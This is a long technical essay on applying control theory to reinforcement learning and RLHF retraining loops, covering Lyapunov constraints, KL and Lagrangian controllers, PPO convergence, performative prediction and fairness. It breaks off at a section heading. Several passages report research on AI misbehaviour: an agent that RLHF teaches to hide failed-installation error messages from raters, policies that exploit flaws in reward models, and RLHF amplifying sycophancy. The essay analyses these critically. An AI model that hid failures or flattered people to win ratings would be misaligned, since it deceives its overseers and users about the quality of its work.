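The usual way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight until the policy meets the limit. Policies tried along the way may break it. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by starting from a baseline policy that already meets the limit. From the baseline they build a function V of the state, which works like an allowance for future costs. V is never negative, it is 0 once the episode has ended, and it is at most C at the start. At every other state, the baseline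 must satisfy

(expected cost of this step) + (expected V at the next state) ≤ V(x).

The developer may then switch to any other policy that satisfies the same inequality at every state, which requires V to fall, on average, by at least the cost of each step.

Every such policy meets the limit for the whole episode, even though the inequality covers only one step at a time. At the starting state x₀, the inequality gives V(x₀) ≥ E[c₀] + E[V(x₁)]. Applying it again at x₁ gives V(x₀) ≥ E[c₀ + c₁] + E[V(x₂)]. Repeating this until the end of the episode, where V is 0, shows that the expected total cost is at most V(x₀), which is at most C.

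The baseline's own expected future cost would do as V, but it leaves little room for a better policy. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance ε to every step. If the baseline's average total cost is D and its episodes last N steps on average, one of their formulas is

ε = (C − D)/N,

which spreads the unused part of the limit evenly.

Suppose a robot makes a trip in two legs. On each leg it can go the long way, with a 5% chance of a collision, or take a short cut, with a 20% chance. The limit is an average of 0.2 collisions per trip. The baseline always goes the long way and averages 0.1 collisions, so ε = (0.2 − 0.1)/2 = 0.05. V is then 0.2 at the start, 0.1 after the first leg and 0 at the end, which allows 0.1 expected collisions per leg. If the robot takes the short cut with probability p, it averages 0.05 + 0.15p collisions per leg, so p can be at most one third. With p at one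 third on both legs, the robot averages exactly 0.2 collisions per trip, which is the limit.

If the short cut saves more time on the first leg, a better policy would take it two thirds of the time on that leg and never on the second. That policy also averages 0.2 collisions (0.15 + 0.05), but the rule forbids it because the first leg averages more than 0.1 collisions. Giving the first leg the whole unused allowance would permit it. But a developer generally can't tell how to divide the allowance without already knowing the best policy, so the method guarantees that a policy meets the limit but not that it is the best.

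Chow and colleagues repeat the procedure, using each improved policy as the baseline for the next V. They prove that if the first policy meets the limit, every later one does too, and that performance never declines from one policy to the next. The proof assumes that the developer knows the costs and transition probabilities exactly.

### From a grid to an office corridor

In the original experiments, an agent had to cross a 25 × 25 grid in as few moves as possible while passing through at most five obstacles on average, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. When the agent knew the layout and the probabilities, the repeated Lyapunov procedure met the limit at every density of obstacles and still found short routes. The Lagrangian method found close to the best routes but began to break the limit as obstacles became more common.

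Chow and colleagues also tested versions in which neural networks learnt the costs from experience. In their experiments, once these versions found a safe policy, all later policies were also safe. This isn't guaranteed, because the networks only approximate V.

The approximation's weakness became clear when the method was applied to robots, because continuous control involves infinitely many states and nobody can check an inequality at each of them. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) tests two substitutes. One adjusts the policy's parameters so that the constraint holds on average over a sample of states. The other adds a final layer to the policy that replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies an approximate constraint. In simulated tasks, such as running under a speed limit, both stayed below the constraint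 limit after a short period of learning, while the Lagrangian method hovered around it.

The next task was to navigate a building while keeping the total energy of collisions below a limit. Every algorithm exceeded the limit, including the Lyapunov ones. The researchers attributed this to approximation error and randomness, and thought they had perhaps set the limit too low. They still ran one of the policies on a real robot, which drove 500 metres through an office and avoided the people walking there. The method worked quite well in practice, but the guarantee didn't hold once approximations were used.

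### Returning to an equilibrium

A system can satisfy a safety constraint without settling at an equilibrium. For example, a robot could stay within its collision limit while driving in circles. Other researchers use Lyapunov functions for their original purpose, to show that a system returns to an equilibrium.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) starts with a policy that has a small region of attraction, meaning it can balance a system only when the system is already near its equilibrium. The method fits a statistical model of how the system moves, with error bars. A state counts as safe if the Lyapunov function V falls at the next step for every outcome within the error bars. The algorithm then takes actions it has shown to be safe where the model is most uncertain, uses the data to narrow the error bars, and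 picks the policy with the largest provable region of attraction. In a simulation, it trained a neural network to balance a pendulum without the pendulum ever falling over during training.

This works only if the true motion lies within the error bars and similar states lead to similar outcomes. The algorithm also checks V on a grid of states and adds a margin to cover the states between grid points. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum, described by its angle and speed, needs 10,000 checks, and a ten-dimensional system needs 10²⁰.

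Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, try to replace the grid with recordings of the system. They record M runs of T steps and compute the average change in V per step, plus a small term that is larger further from the equilibrium, so V has to fall faster there. If the result is at most −ε and the runs are long enough, then by their theorem the system is stable with a probability that approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

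However, the two conditions seem incompatible. Adding up the changes in V along a run cancels all the intermediate values, so V falls by at most V_max/T per step on average, where V_max is the theorem's upper limit on V. But the required run length implies that ε is larger than V_max · T^γ/T, for some γ between 0 and 1. Since T^γ is at least 1, no recordings can satisfy both conditions. The simulation is better evidence for the approach. An algorithm based on the approach steadied a pole on a moving cart from several starting positions, while the standard algorithm it extends left the cart away from its target and the pole swinging.

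Robot engineers can also put a Lyapunov function V into the reward. A control Lyapunov function is one that some available action can always lower by at least a fixed fraction. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Olkin, Compton and Ames, 2026) penalizes the robot for the current value of V and adds a further penalty whenever V falls by less than a fraction λ in one step. The paper proves that under the best policy for these penalties, the expected future penalty shrinks by at least a fraction λ per step near the equilibrium. It checks the bounds on two simple simulated systems and then uses the method to make a humanoid robot walk. The proof covers only the best policy, which training may not reach, and it requires engineers to design V beforehand from the robot's physics.

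### What the method would need from a chat model

Methods based on regions of attraction are hard to apply to a chat model, because nobody can specify a state it ought to return to, as an engineer can for a pendulum. Limiting a quantity such as the rate of harmful answers is a more natural fit, since developers already want to keep that rate low. Chow and colleagues' method needs only a safe baseline, a way to observe the quantity being limited, and knowledge of how one state leads to the next.

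Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, object that in many complex tasks nobody has a safe policy to begin with. A chat developer could start with a model that refuses almost everything, though refusing can also hurt someone who needs help. A more useful baseline would have to be tested for safety. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is harmful, the developer would have to check about 30,000 answers and find none harmful. The result would apply only to prompts like those in the test. Jeddi and colleagues warn that neural networks tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, which can lead an agent that was safe in training to break its constraints later.

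The cost is harder to observe than an obstacle on a grid, so developers usually train a cost model on people's judgements of harm, much as they train a reward model. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses one 7-billion-parameter model to score how helpful an answer is and another of the same size to score how harmful it is. If a cost model misses a fifth of all harmful answers, a measured harm rate of 1% means a true rate of 1.25%. Training can widen this gap, because the policy incurs no penalty for the kinds of harm that the model misses, and the limit doesn't cover harms that nobody labels.

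A chat model is easier to handle than a robot in one respect, because its next state is known exactly while it writes an answer. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to that text. But there are too many states to compute V for each one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible texts of 24 tokens. A neural network would have to approximate V, as in the navigation task where every algorithm went over the limit. Once the answer is finished, the next state depends on the user's reply, which no exact rule can predict.

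A developer might still use a Lyapunov constraint to limit the modelled harm within single answers, but that would not make the retraining loop safe. As Berkenkamp and colleagues put it, safety is "a property of states under a fixed policy". Their theorem covers a sequence of states under one policy, whereas retraining produces a sequence of policies. Chow and colleagues come closer because they give a guarantee for every policy in a sequence, but that guarantee assumes the costs and dynamics stay the same. In a retraining loop, new labels change the cost model, and people's changing habits alter the dynamics.

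In the example of the two legs, suppose the robot takes the short cut a third of the time, and new data then show that the short cut leads to a collision 30% of the time instead of 20%. The same policy now averages 0.27 collisions per trip, which is over the limit, so it can no longer serve as the baseline for the next V. This robot could go back to always taking the long way, but a chat developer who went back to an old model would first have to test it against the new cost model and on current users.

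A safety margin would help if the changes were small. If new data can raise the estimated cost of each step by at most η, a policy whose average cost is below C − Nη will still meet the limit C afterwards. For the robot, η = 0.02 lowers the usable limit from 0.2 to 0.16. With η = 0.1 the usable limit is zero, so even the long way is too dangerous.

### Holding the KL divergence at a target

RLHF developers have used feedback control from early on, for a modest purpose. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that training runs with the same KL penalty κ but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted κ after each batch to hold the KL divergence at a target:

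e(t) = (KL(t) − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

κ(t+1) = κ(t) · (1 + 0.1 · e(t)).

If the target is 8 and the current divergence is 12, the relative error is 0.5. The rule caps this error at 0.2, so it raises κ by 2%. Doubling κ takes at least 35 updates.

A proportional controller responds to the current error, an integral controller to the sum of all errors so far, and a derivative controller to how fast the error is changing. A PID controller combines all three. Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a proportional controller in log space, because the change in log κ is roughly proportional to the error. But κ accumulates these changes, so as a controller of the KL divergence, the rule is closer to integral control. When the divergence falls back to its target, κ stops rising, but it comes down only after the divergence drops below the target.

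This delay may explain a failure reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023). With adaptive control and a starting κ of 0.05, a PPO run's reward rose, then began to fall halfway through. The policy had moved so far from the reference that the KL penalty outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but also a much larger divergence.

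When the rule works, it stabilizes only the average divergence between the policy and the reference. A divergence of 8 lets the policy do something in every answer that the reference did in about one answer in 3,000 (e⁸ ≈ 2,981). The controller responds the same way whether that behavior is an improvement or an annoying habit, such as saying goodbye at every turn.

In return, the rule is the only one of these tools that keeps its meaning when the reward model changes, because it uses only the probabilities from the policy and the reference. As long as the reference stays fixed, holding the divergence at 8 also limits the loop's total drift.

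### Why Lagrange multipliers oscillate

Constrained RLHF applies the Lagrangian method to a language model. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* gives a typical version. Its policy trains with PPO on the adjusted reward r − ξc, where r is the helpfulness score, c is the harm score, and the multiplier ξ sets the price of harm. Between updates of the policy, a basic version of the method changes the price according to how far the average cost is from the limit C:

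ξ(t+1) = ξ(t) + k · (average cost − C),

with ξ never going below zero. Apart from that floor, ξ is its starting value plus k times the sum of all past errors, which is exactly integral control.

Suppose a policy starts out too harmful. The penalty weight rises as long as measured harm is above the limit, so it peaks just as harm falls back to the limit. The high weight then pushes harm well below the limit, making the policy more cautious than necessary, and the weight starts to fall. The weight is lowest when harm rises back to the limit, so harm overshoots again.

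For a simple model of this, let y be the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit and z the amount by which the price exceeds its equilibrium value. With a policy that responds in proportion to the price,

y(t+1) = y(t) − 0.1 · z(t)

z(t+1) = z(t) + 0.1 · y(t).

As in the game of matching pennies, the two values spiral slowly outwards. The cost swings above and below its limit about once every 63 updates, and the swings double in size about every 140 updates. Real policies don't respond so simply, and the floor at zero cuts off part of the swing, so the oscillation often stays bounded.

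Adding a proportional term, which makes the Lagrange multiplier also depend on the current error y, stops the outward spiral. The first equation becomes y(t+1) = 0.9 · y(t) − 0.1 · z(t), and the swings shrink by nearly 5% per update. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) tested this on simulated robots. The plain Lagrangian method made the cost oscillate or overshoot in most of the environments, and a proportional term damped the oscillations. The benefit disappeared when the integral term was too fast. The simple model also predicts this, because its swings shrink only if the proportional gain is larger than k.

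*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies a related remedy to language models. Its algorithm uses predictive updates for both the policy and the multipliers, and the paper proves that the latest policy converges. Many older results prove convergence only for the average over all versions, but a developer would normally release the latest one. In the spiral above, the average over a full swing is close to the equilibrium even though no single version stays there.

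These methods hold the average modelled cost near its limit, but the harm can still be concentrated in a small group. If 2% of users are vulnerable, as in the experiment with the simulated therapist, a limit of 1% harmful answers allows the model to harm half of them if it treats everyone else well. The equilibrium weight on the cost also depends on the reward and cost models, so the controller has to find a new weight whenever developers retrain either model.

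### A PID controller that follows the reward

*SAFE* (Maity, 2026) uses a full PID controller to prevent sudden collapses in a PPO run. The policy incurs a KL penalty only when its divergence from the reference exceeds a threshold. The controller moves this threshold between 0.1 and 0.6 to keep the smoothed reward rising at a target rate of 0.001 per step. If the reward rises faster than the target, the controller raises the threshold, which lets the policy move further from the reference. If the reward rises more slowly or falls, the controller lowers the threshold.

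SAFE also changes the critic, a second network that PPO trains alongside the policy. The critic predicts how much reward an answer will earn, and the policy learns from the difference between this prediction and the actual reward. SAFE trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower prediction, to stop the policy from optimizing for rewards that one critic overestimates.

Maity trained a model with 3 billion parameters for 2,000 steps against a frozen reward model and compared three designs:

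| | PPO | Two critics with simpler KL control | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over the run | 0.689 | 0.672 | 0.725 |
| Average reward in the last 50 steps | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.729 |
| Falls in reward of more than 20% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Spikes in the critic's error | 28 | 1,256 | 435 |

SAFE gave a smoother run, but the final models earned almost the same reward. The spikes show that stabilizing one part of a training run can destabilize another. The paper's very small p-values were calculated as if the training steps were independent, but neighbouring steps in a run are closely related, so the p-values give little evidence of what would happen in a second run. Maity acknowledges that the results cover only one model size, one dataset and one reward model, and that no experiment separated the effect of the PID controller from that of the other changes.

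The target of 0.001 per step is also impossible to sustain. Over 2,000 steps it would raise the reward by 2, but the highest reward in any run was 0.75. The reward soon levels off, so negative errors accumulate in the integral term, which keeps lowering the threshold until it reaches a built-in limit. Much of the apparent adaptation may therefore be a gradual tightening that would happen in any run.

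The opposite case is a greater risk for a retraining loop. When a policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, its reward often rises quickly. The controller treats rising reward as progress, so it lets the policy move further from the reference just when a tighter limit would be most useful. Maity suggests that the cautious critics and the rest of the design might make SAFE more resistant to such exploits, but has not tested this.

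SAFE's estimate of the KL divergence was probably biased. It averaged −0.05 over the run's 2,000 steps, but a true KL divergence can't be negative. Single estimates can be negative by chance, as Maity explains, but chance is unlikely to explain an average over that many steps. A controller that relies on a biased estimate can hold the estimate steady while the true divergence is at the wrong value.

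### What the convergence proof for PPO covers

Engineers can tune a controller by trial and error, but a guarantee requires a proof that the controlled training run will converge. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) gives such a proof for the usual form of PPO, which uses clipping to remove the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates.

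The difficulty is that the policy and the critic form a feedback loop of their own. A wrong prediction from the critic pushes the policy in a wrong direction, and every change in the policy changes what the critic should predict. Su and colleagues summarise this feedback in a coupling coefficient q, which is proportional to

(policy's step size / critic's step size)².

If q is below 1, the analysis can bound the averages, over the run, of the squared gradient of the policy's objective and the squared distance between the critic and the best critic for the current policy. Both bounds contain the factor 1/(1 − q), so the feedback can double the other errors at q = 0.5 and multiply them by ten at q = 0.9. Halving the policy's step size relative to the critic's cuts q to a quarter of its value. A value above 1 is inconclusive, as with the bounds on loop gain. q is zero when the policy learns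 from complete observed rewards instead of the critic's forecasts of them, or when an episode has only one step, such as when a whole answer counts as a single action.

With fixed settings, some error remains however long training runs, because PPO reuses each batch of answers several times and clips some of the updates. To remove it, the developer has to shrink the step sizes, tighten the limit on how far the policy moves per batch, and collect larger batches as the run gets longer. Both averages then fall in proportion to T^(−2/5) after T updates. Making them ten times smaller takes about 316 times as many updates and 3,200 times as many fresh samples.

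A policy can have a small gradient and still be poor. The proof also assumes that the critic can represent the true expected rewards exactly and that every relevant action keeps some minimum probability. One of the error terms is small only if the batch is large compared with the number of possible episodes, which is about 10¹¹³ for a text of 24 tokens. A second version of the theorem replaces this number with one based on the number of states, which is also impractically large for language. Su and colleagues say that their guarantees don't cover neural PPO in general, and they tested the mechanisms on toy problems with two and eight steps.

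They also assume that "the reward mechanism is fixed during training". That is true of most single runs of RLHF, so the theorem describes the gradient loop within such a run. When the developers replace the reward model, the next run has a different objective, and the proof does not limit how far its endpoint lies from the previous run's endpoint. The retraining loop can therefore still be unstable, as in the one-number example of reward-model retraining.

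## If the loop settles, does it settle where people would want?

A convergence proof compares each version of a model with the next. It doesn't compare the final version with all the others that the developer could have released. Perdomo and colleagues make that comparison with the performative risk,

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ),

which scores every model on the data that its own deployment would produce. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A performatively stable model only has to be the best fit to the data that it produces itself.

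### Stable and optimal models

In one of their examples, an event happens with probability ½ + μ + Lθ, and the model predicts ½ + θ, so each prediction partly fulfils itself. For a second, equally large group, all the signs after the ½ are reversed. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − L), and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2L). With μ = L = 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% for the first group, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the event happens 77% of the time. Its forecasts are biased, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes outcomes more certain and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. "Optimal" here means best by the developer's loss function, and the people being steered might prefer the stable model.

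Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model can't be further apart than

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2 · L_z · L/γ,

where θ_PO is optimal, θ_PS is stable, and L_z limits how much the loss changes per unit change in a data point. To see why, let d be the distance between them. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss higher than the stable model's by at least (γ/2)d². On its own data, the optimal model does at least as well as the stable model does on its own. So switching from its own data to the stable model's must raise the optimal model's loss by at least (γ/2)d², and that switch can raise it by at most L_z · L · d.

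If people barely react, L is small and a stable model is nearly optimal. If they react more strongly, the bound can be useless. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the worst one available. The loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², and people respond with z = Lθ. With β = γ = 1 and L = 0.8, θ could represent the effort, from 0 to 10, that a developer puts into supporting a rare language. The effort adds θ²/2 to the loss, and its benefit, θ times the demand z, reduces the loss. Demand is 0.8 times the effort because people stop writing in a language that the model handles badly.

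For any given demand, the best effort equals the demand, so retraining takes the effort from 10 to 8, 6.4, 5.1 and eventually 0. The net benefit, 0.3θ² for an effort of θ, goes from 30 to 19.2, 12.3, 7.9 and eventually 0. Each cut looks sensible when the developer makes it because it raises the net benefit at the current demand. At a demand of 8, reducing the effort from 10 to 8 raises the net benefit from 30 to 32, but then demand falls to 6.4 and the net benefit drops to 19.2.

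The loop gain ρ is 0.8 here, so the contraction theorem applies, and the distance to zero is a valid Lyapunov function. The bound on the gap is 16, which is larger than the whole range of permitted models. In this example the stable model is the best one when ρ is below ½ and the worst when ρ is between ½ and 1. Miller and colleagues also prove, under an extra condition on how people respond, that the performative risk is bowl-shaped whenever ρ is below ½. A developer could then find the optimal model by trying small changes and keeping those that help. Retraining converges for gains up to 1, so when the gain is between ½ and 1, a developer can prove that retraining converges without any assurance that the resulting model is good.

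### Predictions that make themselves true

A harmful model can even become more accurate after deployment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give fewer end-stage patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre trains a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only patients with a good forecast. Patients with slow-growing tumours get better forecasts, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit more from it.

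In an invented example, the two groups are equally large. With treatment, 60% of the slow-tumour patients and 40% of the fast-tumour patients survive six months; without it, 60% and 20% do. When the centre starts using the model, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, but the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor (counting ties as half) rises from 0.60 to 0.71. If the centre retrains, the new model predicts 60% and 20%. With a cutoff of 50%, the fast-tumour patients again go untreated, so the harmful policy is performatively stable.

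A model's accuracy can fall because its predictions helped people. If doctors successfully treat the patients whom a model calls high-risk, its predictions stop coming true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, if a model's predicted probabilities are right both before and after deployment, then deploying it changed nobody's outcome.

### How a loop avoids the better option

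The cancer centre stops collecting data on treated fast-growing tumours, so it never sees its mistake. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which people's beliefs match everything they observe, but nobody tests the beliefs about the options they avoid. The agent in the example by Shi and colleagues never stops refitting its internal code, yet it could still reach such an equilibrium by settling on option S when it would earn more from option E.

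Each choice activates two of the three features the code must represent. S never activates features 1 and 2 together, so an agent that mostly picks S can store both in the same direction with almost no interference. E activates that pair half the time, and when they share a direction, they interfere with each other and spoil the result. With E's basic reward 0.5 higher than S's, the boundary between the two regions of attraction is at a 43.6% chance of picking E. For an agent that starts at 40%, E earns about 0.32 less than S, so the agent picks E less often, and the code then becomes even less suited to E.

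The agent's average return rises throughout, from about −0.2 to 0, so a developer watching only returns would see steady progress while the agent settled on the worse option.

Forcing the agent to explore doesn't necessarily remove the trap. Shi and colleagues prove that the trap remains even if the agent must pick E a minimum share of the time, as long as that minimum is below about 38%. Stored data can act as an anchor and remove the trap, but the anchor has to be large. In this example, E's share of the training data would have to stay above 43.6%, no matter how rarely the agent now picks E.

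The effect also appeared in neural networks trained with PPO. All 100 runs that started with a high preference for E ended up favouring it, but only four of the 100 that started with a low preference did. When the networks had more capacity, every run ended up favouring E from either start. These were small artificial tasks with correct rewards. A chatbot that rarely disagrees with its users could get into a similar state, because its developers would collect few examples of disagreement done well.

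### What ratings cannot show

Control engineers call a system observable if its measured outputs are enough to work out its state. A retraining loop that measures only ratings is usually not observable.

Suppose an answer has quality q = 5 and flattery s = 0. Raters score it at q + s, its true value to them is q − s, and the developer trains towards a score of 10. The squared error V = (10 − q − s)² starts at 25. If flattery is easier to change than quality, training may close half the remaining gap each round through flattery alone:

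| Round | Flattery s | Rating q + s | V | True value q − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 8.75 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

V is a Lyapunov function that falls every round, and it proves that the rating converges to 10. But V is zero for every answer with q + s = 10, whether the answer is excellent (q = 10, s = 0) or worthless, like this one. If training had divided the gap evenly between quality and flattery, the rating would still have doubled, but the true value would have stayed at 5.

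Hiring more raters doesn't help if they all score q + s. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when shared working conditions bias raters in the same way, they agree with each other, so quality checks based on agreement don't remove the bias.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Whenever the policy that looks best to the raters differs from the truly best one, it must lead them to overestimate its results more than the best policy would, sacrifice real value to stop them from underestimating its work, or both. In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages from a failed installation. If users tend to assume the installation worked when they see no errors, RLHF teaches the agent to hide them, even with unlimited comparisons. An agent that sacrifices value to avoid being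 underestimated might instead print long logs that nobody wants.

Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see, and in three of four small tests this produced the best policy. But even if developers knew exactly what raters believed, they can still be unable to work out what raters want. For example, a successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the agent switched off the error messages, so developers can learn only an average of the values of those two outcomes from the ratings.

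Optimisation can greatly amplify a small bias in the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that RLHF makes a model agree with a user's false belief more often exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average of e^(r/κ) than correcting ones. Suppose the reward model scores all agreeing answers 0.1 points higher, and κ = 0.1. A model that agreed half the time will then agree 73% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree 2.7% of the time. But if each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference and the bias persists, the
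second model will agree more than half the time after the fifth round.

Evidence from real users suggests that the bias exists but has limits. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophancy raised people's ratings of response quality (by 0.38 in the study's regression) and their wish to return (by 0.51), and lowered their willingness to repair a conflict (by 0.53). In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people each used one of four versions of a model to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. When simulated users pressed the models to change their answers, accuracy was 82% for a version told to put accuracy first, 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for a strongly sycophantic one. The human participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

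However, they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. People's taste for flattery may level off. If so, the straight line q + s overestimates how far ratings would push a loop. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark, so it may have been near the point where that happens.

### Good averages and badly served minorities

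Even a perfect measure of value can mislead a developer who averages it over all users. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two groups of users, which we can imagine as wanting terse answers (−1) and detailed ones (+1). The model uses one level of detail, θ, for everybody, and each user's loss is the squared distance between θ and what they want. After each round, a fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays, and equal numbers of new users join both groups.

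The compromise θ = 0 is a fair fixed point, with a loss of 1 for everyone, but it is unstable. A small difference in size between the groups grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, per round and doubles in about seven rounds. The model moves towards the larger group, more of the smaller group leave, and the loop approaches a state that serves the larger group perfectly. The smaller group's loss rises from 1 to 4, while the average loss falls from 1 towards 0 because so few of the badly served users remain. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can improve in this way. A developer who used the average loss as a Lyapunov function would be proving that the loop converges to a state in which nearly all of the smaller group has left.

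A limit on average harm gives a small group little protection, as with the vulnerable 2% of simulated users. In this loop, the smaller group's share keeps shrinking, so the limit protects it less and less.

Groups can also fare differently when nobody leaves. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a selection test in which 70% of applicants can easily improve their measured features and 30% can barely improve theirs. Retraining raises the cutoff to offset the improvements. The cutoff settles at a value that classifies everyone in the first group correctly but only 88% of the second.

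Hashimoto and colleagues propose training for the worst plausible mixture of users instead of the actual one, a method that doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. In a test of text autocompletion, it made minority users more satisfied. But Jin and colleagues show that standard versions of such remedies, including penalties on the difference between groups' losses, can prevent retraining from converging, so they had to design new ones that kept the loop stable.

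### Whose preferences count?

RLHF fits one reward model to all raters, even when they want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes this as constructing a "mythical" representative user. It defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained model's average utility.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 2 points and 40% prefer B by 10 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 53% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. But B is better on average by 2.8 points (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2). A 10-point preference produces hardly more wins than a 5-point one, so the win rate barely reflects how strongly the minority prefers B. More comparisons would only make the reward model more likely to rank A higher.

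Counting points equally is itself a choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, if people's utilities are modeled as linear, aligning an AI model is a problem in social choice, the theory of voting rules. One rule it examines picks a rater at random and follows that person's preferences, so raters have no reason to misreport theirs.

Stability analysis gives no reason to prefer one stable rule for combining feedback over another. If three users want answers of 100, 100 and 400 words, the loop settles stably at 200 words if it minimises squared error and at 100 if it minimises absolute error.

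Asking people after the loop has settled doesn't answer the question either, because their preferences may have changed along with the model. In winner lock-in, for example, everyone ends up approving of the only remaining output.

### Why a settled loop may still be useful

Stability has practical advantages even when the equilibrium isn't good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a developer can check for it with current data by refitting the model and seeing whether the result is any better. Optimality is much harder to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that this requires comparing the model with every alternative, each on the data it would produce. A settled loop also gives testers time. If the model and its users stay roughly the same, a problem that takes six months to find is still there to fix, whereas in a diverging loop the test results apply to a model that no longer exists.

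The developer can then try to move the equilibrium by changing the reward, the anchor or some other part of the loop. In the one-number loop for answer length, the equilibrium is b/(1 − a), so with a = 0.5, raising b by 0.1 (10 words) eventually lengthens answers by 20 words. Changing the model directly would have no lasting effect, because the loop would return to its old equilibrium.

This argument is strong when the loop has one equilibrium, the developer can measure what matters, and the harm in the meantime is tolerable. The cancer centre doesn't meet the last two conditions, because its accuracy figures look good while patients die earlier.

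Knowing how people respond matters more than knowing whether the loop has settled. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the response first, then choosing the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. In the rare-language example, a developer who deployed efforts of 10 and 5 would see demands of 8 and 4. If the response is a straight line, those two results are enough to work out that an effort of 10 is best. The developer could do this before the loop settles, and waiting until then would leave the language with no users to study.

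When the loop has several equilibria, stability can make a bad one harder to leave. The agent that always picks S would keep getting the same discouraging result from small trials of E. To escape, it would have to pick E more than 43.6% of the time and refit its code before judging the result. A cautious A/B test can fail to dislodge a bad model for the same reason, although this stability also protects a good model from a bad week of ratings.

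## Can developers measure and correct the loop while it runs?

Most stability conditions depend on how strongly people react to a model, which developers rarely know before release. Developers could monitor the loop as it runs and correct it when it drifts off target. A thermostat controls a room's temperature this way, without predicting how the air will move.

### Alignment as feedback control

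One proposal for models that keep learning treats alignment as a feedback control problem. Good values trained into a model may not survive later updates, so developers would test the model after each update and push it back towards a target. They would need sensors, such as behavioural tests or tools for examining the model's internal workings, and actuators, such as further training or a new system prompt. They would also need to define the target clearly and correct the model faster than it drifts.

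Suppose each update multiplies a deviation from the target by 1.1. After 50 updates, the deviation is 117 times as large. If developers also subtract 20% of the deviation at each update, the factor falls to 0.9, and after 50 updates about 0.5% of the deviation remains. They don't need to know the growth factor exactly, since the same correction shrinks the deviation for any factor between 0 and 1.2. But a correction in the wrong direction would raise the factor to 1.3 and make the deviation grow faster.

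*Out of Control* (2025) argues for applying formal control theory to alignment. It divides an AI system into ten layers, each with its own measurable signals and ways to intervene. The middle layers cover how the model learns and represents things, and the top ones include human values and regulation. Ideally, each layer would come with a guarantee, such as a limit on the gain from its inputs to its outputs, but nobody has yet measured such limits for a retraining loop.

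Small controllers of this kind already exist. In *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (2026), a language model makes predictions from a prompt, and a noisy sensor reports whether each one was right. A PID controller uses the history of reported errors to determine when a language model should rewrite the prompt. Using the history avoids overreaction to false reports. If the sensor reports 20% of correct predictions as errors, rewriting after every reported error would change a perfect prompt about once every five steps. Waiting for three reported errors in a row would change it about once every 155 steps, though the controller would also respond later to real errors.

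### The target and the sensor

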